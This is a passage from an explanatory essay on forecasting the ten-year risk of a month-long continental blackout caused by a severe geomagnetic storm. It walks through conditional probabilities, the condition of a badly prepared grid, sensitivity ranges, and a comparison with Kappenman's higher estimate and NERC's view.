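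"Protect the grid" also needs a definition. Operators can reduce the danger by switching off exposed lines or by islanding (temporarily disconnecting parts of the grid), but they may have little time to choose where. The system in Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) predicts, 30 to 60 minutes before a storm arrives, where damage is likely.

### A badly prepared grid

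Some grids are badly prepared for a storm, with old transformers, few spares and no rehearsed plan. Poor preparation makes each of the last three conditions more likely, so it is a common factor. The forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the grid is badly prepared, and estimates the probabilities of the three conditions again, both for a badly prepared grid and for one that isn't.

| Grid | Probability | Operators fail | Too many transformers lost | Replacement takes over a month | Product of the last three |
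|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly prepared | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 39.2% |
| Well prepared | 60% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 1.2% |

Each condition keeps its old average. For operators failing, for example, 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 is still 0.4. But the chance of a month-long blackout is now

0.1 × (0.4 × 0.392 + 0.6 × 0.012) = 0.0164

or about 1.6%, twice the first answer. She could have reached the same figure without the table by writing 10%, 40%, 55% and 75%. The last two are higher than before because a grid that has already failed to protect itself is probably a badly prepared one.

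Some links run the other way. *Coming down to earth*, an article from the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports an argument by two engineers at the transformer manufacturer ABB. They argue that a storm distorts the current almost at once but takes minutes or hours to overheat a transformer, so safety equipment should disconnect the transformer before much damage occurs. If many transformers disconnect together, they cause a blackout, but operators can switch the grid back on afterwards. An excerpt from a report by PNNL, an American government laboratory, recommends new protective relays for this purpose and warns that they may make smaller disruptions more likely.

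If "fail to protect the grid" included every blackout, some failures would make the loss of transformers less likely. The forecaster therefore has to define it as leaving vulnerable transformers connected while the storm drives current through them. Québec's collapse was partly a success under that definition. According to GiveWell, the grid's self-protection largely worked, and the two transformers lost there failed because of a surge from hydroelectric dams, not the storm's own currents.

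### Routes missing from the list

The forecaster next supposes each condition false and looks for a way the blackout could still happen.

A shortage of spares is not strictly necessary, because replacing a transformer can take one to two months even when a spare is available elsewhere in Britain, according to Hapgood and colleagues. The table gives a 1.8% chance that a severe storm hits and operators fail but there are enough spares. If one in ten of those cases still leaves much of a continent dark for over a month, that adds 0.18 percentage points to the estimate.

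A storm of Carrington size may not be necessary either. After a storm in 2003, eight transformers in South Africa deteriorated and failed over weeks or months. GiveWell suggests that moderate currents may be especially harmful because they can damage a transformer without triggering the equipment that would disconnect it. Love's 25% per cycle is about 23% in ten years, which leaves roughly 13% for storms stronger than the one in 1989 but below the Carrington threshold. If one in a hundred of those led to a month-long blackout, they would add 0.13 percentage points.

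She sets aside another 0.09% for routes she hasn't thought of. Together the three come to 0.4%, which raises the estimate to about 2%.

### Splitting the storm in two

A severe storm requires a strong eruption that reaches the Earth with its magnetic field pointing the right way. *Short term Variability of the Sun Earth System* (2015) describes a very fast eruption with a strong magnetic field that caused no great storm. Its field pointed north, which left the Earth's own field unusually quiet.

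The forecaster can therefore split "a severe storm hits" into a 20% chance that a strong enough eruption arrives and a 50% chance that its field then points south. The product is still 10%, so the estimate stays at 2%.

If she had kept the 10% and multiplied it by 50% for the direction of the field, she would have wrongly halved her estimate. Riley and Love's figures are for storms, not eruptions, so they already exclude eruptions that arrive with a harmless field. Multiplying by 50% would be right only if her 10% had been the chance of an eruption reaching the Earth.

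### What it takes to keep the lights on

Now suppose a severe storm is coming. To avoid serious trouble, the continent needs a usable warning (80%), operators who act on it in time (75%), and a grid that then keeps running or restarts smoothly (90%). The first two multiply to 60%, which matches the 40% chance that operators fail. All three multiply to 54%.

The requirements on this list are not strictly necessary, because operators may be caught unprepared and still restore power within a week. Someone who had written only this list might overlook this, treat the other 46% as disasters, and put the ten-year risk at 4.6%, nearly six times the figure from the first list.

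The main estimate gives a month-long blackout in about 18% of severe storms, including those in which the spares are sufficient but slow to install. In another 28%, something goes wrong but power returns within the month. The estimate therefore depends on power returning within the month in about six in ten failures, which was not in the list of conditions for a blackout. If she thought this would happen in only three in ten, the risk from severe storms alone would be 3.2%.

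The Québec blackout partly supports the six-in-ten figure, since operators there restored 83% of the power within nine hours. But GiveWell's *Geomagnetic Storms* (2015) describes the 1859 storm as about twice as powerful as the Québec one, and after a continental blackout, the neighbours an operator would turn to for help may have lost power too.

### A much higher direct estimate

John Kappenman, a consultant on geomagnetic storms, told GiveWell that each year there is a 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 chance of a storm that could destroy transformers around the world and cause a global blackout lasting years. Over ten years, the chance is about 5% to 10%, and the outcome is even worse than the one on the forecaster's list.

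Kappenman's storm, at 1 in 100 a year, is about as likely as hers, so the gap must come from what happens after the storm. Starting from the 1.6% for the listed conditions, she can treat each one as certain in turn. The risk rises to 2.6% if operators are certain to fail, 2.6% if the loss of too many transformers is certain, and 2.2% if slow replacement is certain. No single change closes the gap, but making the first two certain together gives 5%, and making all three certain gives 10%.

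In Kappenman's account, those first two conditions amount to one claim, that a great storm would destroy large numbers of transformers whatever operators do. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, concluded instead that the most likely result was unstable or collapsing voltage (NERC 2012). GiveWell quotes NERC's view that such a blackout could last for hours and do little damage to equipment. To represent this view, the forecaster might put the chance of losing too many transformers at 10% on a badly prepared grid and 1% on a well prepared one. The estimate from the listed conditions is then only 0.2%.

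The disagreement may also be partly about the storm itself. GiveWell notes that Kappenman's scenario applies a magnetic disturbance recorded at one place in Sweden to a band across the United States, and that the original figure may have been double the true value. If the damage requires a storm that strong over that large an area, 10% is too high a probability for the storm.

### Which number matters most

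Halving any number in a product halves the answer, so the most important numbers are those that could be wrong by the largest multiple. The table varies one number at a time and leaves out the 0.4% for alternative routes. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for a badly prepared grid and the second for a well prepared one.

| Number varied | Low value | High value | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
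| Severe storm | 3% | 12% | 0.5% to 2.0% |
| Badly prepared grid | 20% | 60% | 0.9% to 2.4% |
| Operators fail | 50%, 10% | 90%, 40% | 1.2% to 2.2% |
| Too many transformers lost | 10%, 1% | 100%, 100% | 0.2% to 2.6% |
| Replacement takes over a month | 60%, 10% | 100%, 100% | 1.2% to 2.2% |

The loss of transformers matters most, and the evidence is mixed. In *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024) simulated a once-in-250-years storm. They estimated that overheated transformers would cut off power to about 5.7 million Americans, and Eos gives up to 5 million for the version published in 2026. That is less than 2% of the US population, far short of much of a continent. But the model leaves out voltage collapse and failures that spread across the grid, so Oughton and colleagues treat their results as a lower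 bound. Engineers who ran large currents through real transformers were also mostly reassured, though GiveWell points out that they did not test old transformers carrying a normal load through a real storm.

Looking for a range also exposed a problem with the 50% for slow replacement. This condition applies only after the spares have run out. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* reports an average wait of 128 weeks for a new power transformer in the second quarter of 2025, so replacement within a month is almost impossible unless someone can borrow or repair a transformer. The forecaster may have been thinking of operators restoring power by rerouting it around the missing transformers. In that case the condition should be "power stays off for over a month", and 50% may be reasonable. If she means replacement, the figure should be close to 100%, which would raise her total from 2% to about 2.6%.

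### What the first number hid

The original 0.8% doesn't show how much the risk depends on preparation. With the listed conditions alone, a badly prepared grid has a 3.9% risk of a month-long blackout and a well prepared one has a 0.12% risk. A government that reads only the average might spend its money on better storm statistics. It would learn more about its own risk, without waiting for a storm, by counting its spare transformers and checking their age.

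The size of that difference is still a judgement. Suppose the forecaster had thought preparation mattered less and given the three conditions 50%, 50% and 60% on a badly prepared grid and 33%, 33% and 43% on a well prepared one. The averages would again be about 40%, 40% and 50%, but the risk would be 0.9%, barely above the first answer. Anyone can confirm that the averages match and that the split storm probability still comes to 10%, but too few great storms have been recorded to show which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

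She also had to judge how often slow installation of spares would leave a continent in blackout, and how wide to make the ranges in the last table. The 0.09% for unknown routes is the least supported estimate. Raising it to 0.5% would bring the total to about 2.5%, and she had no evidence against doing so.
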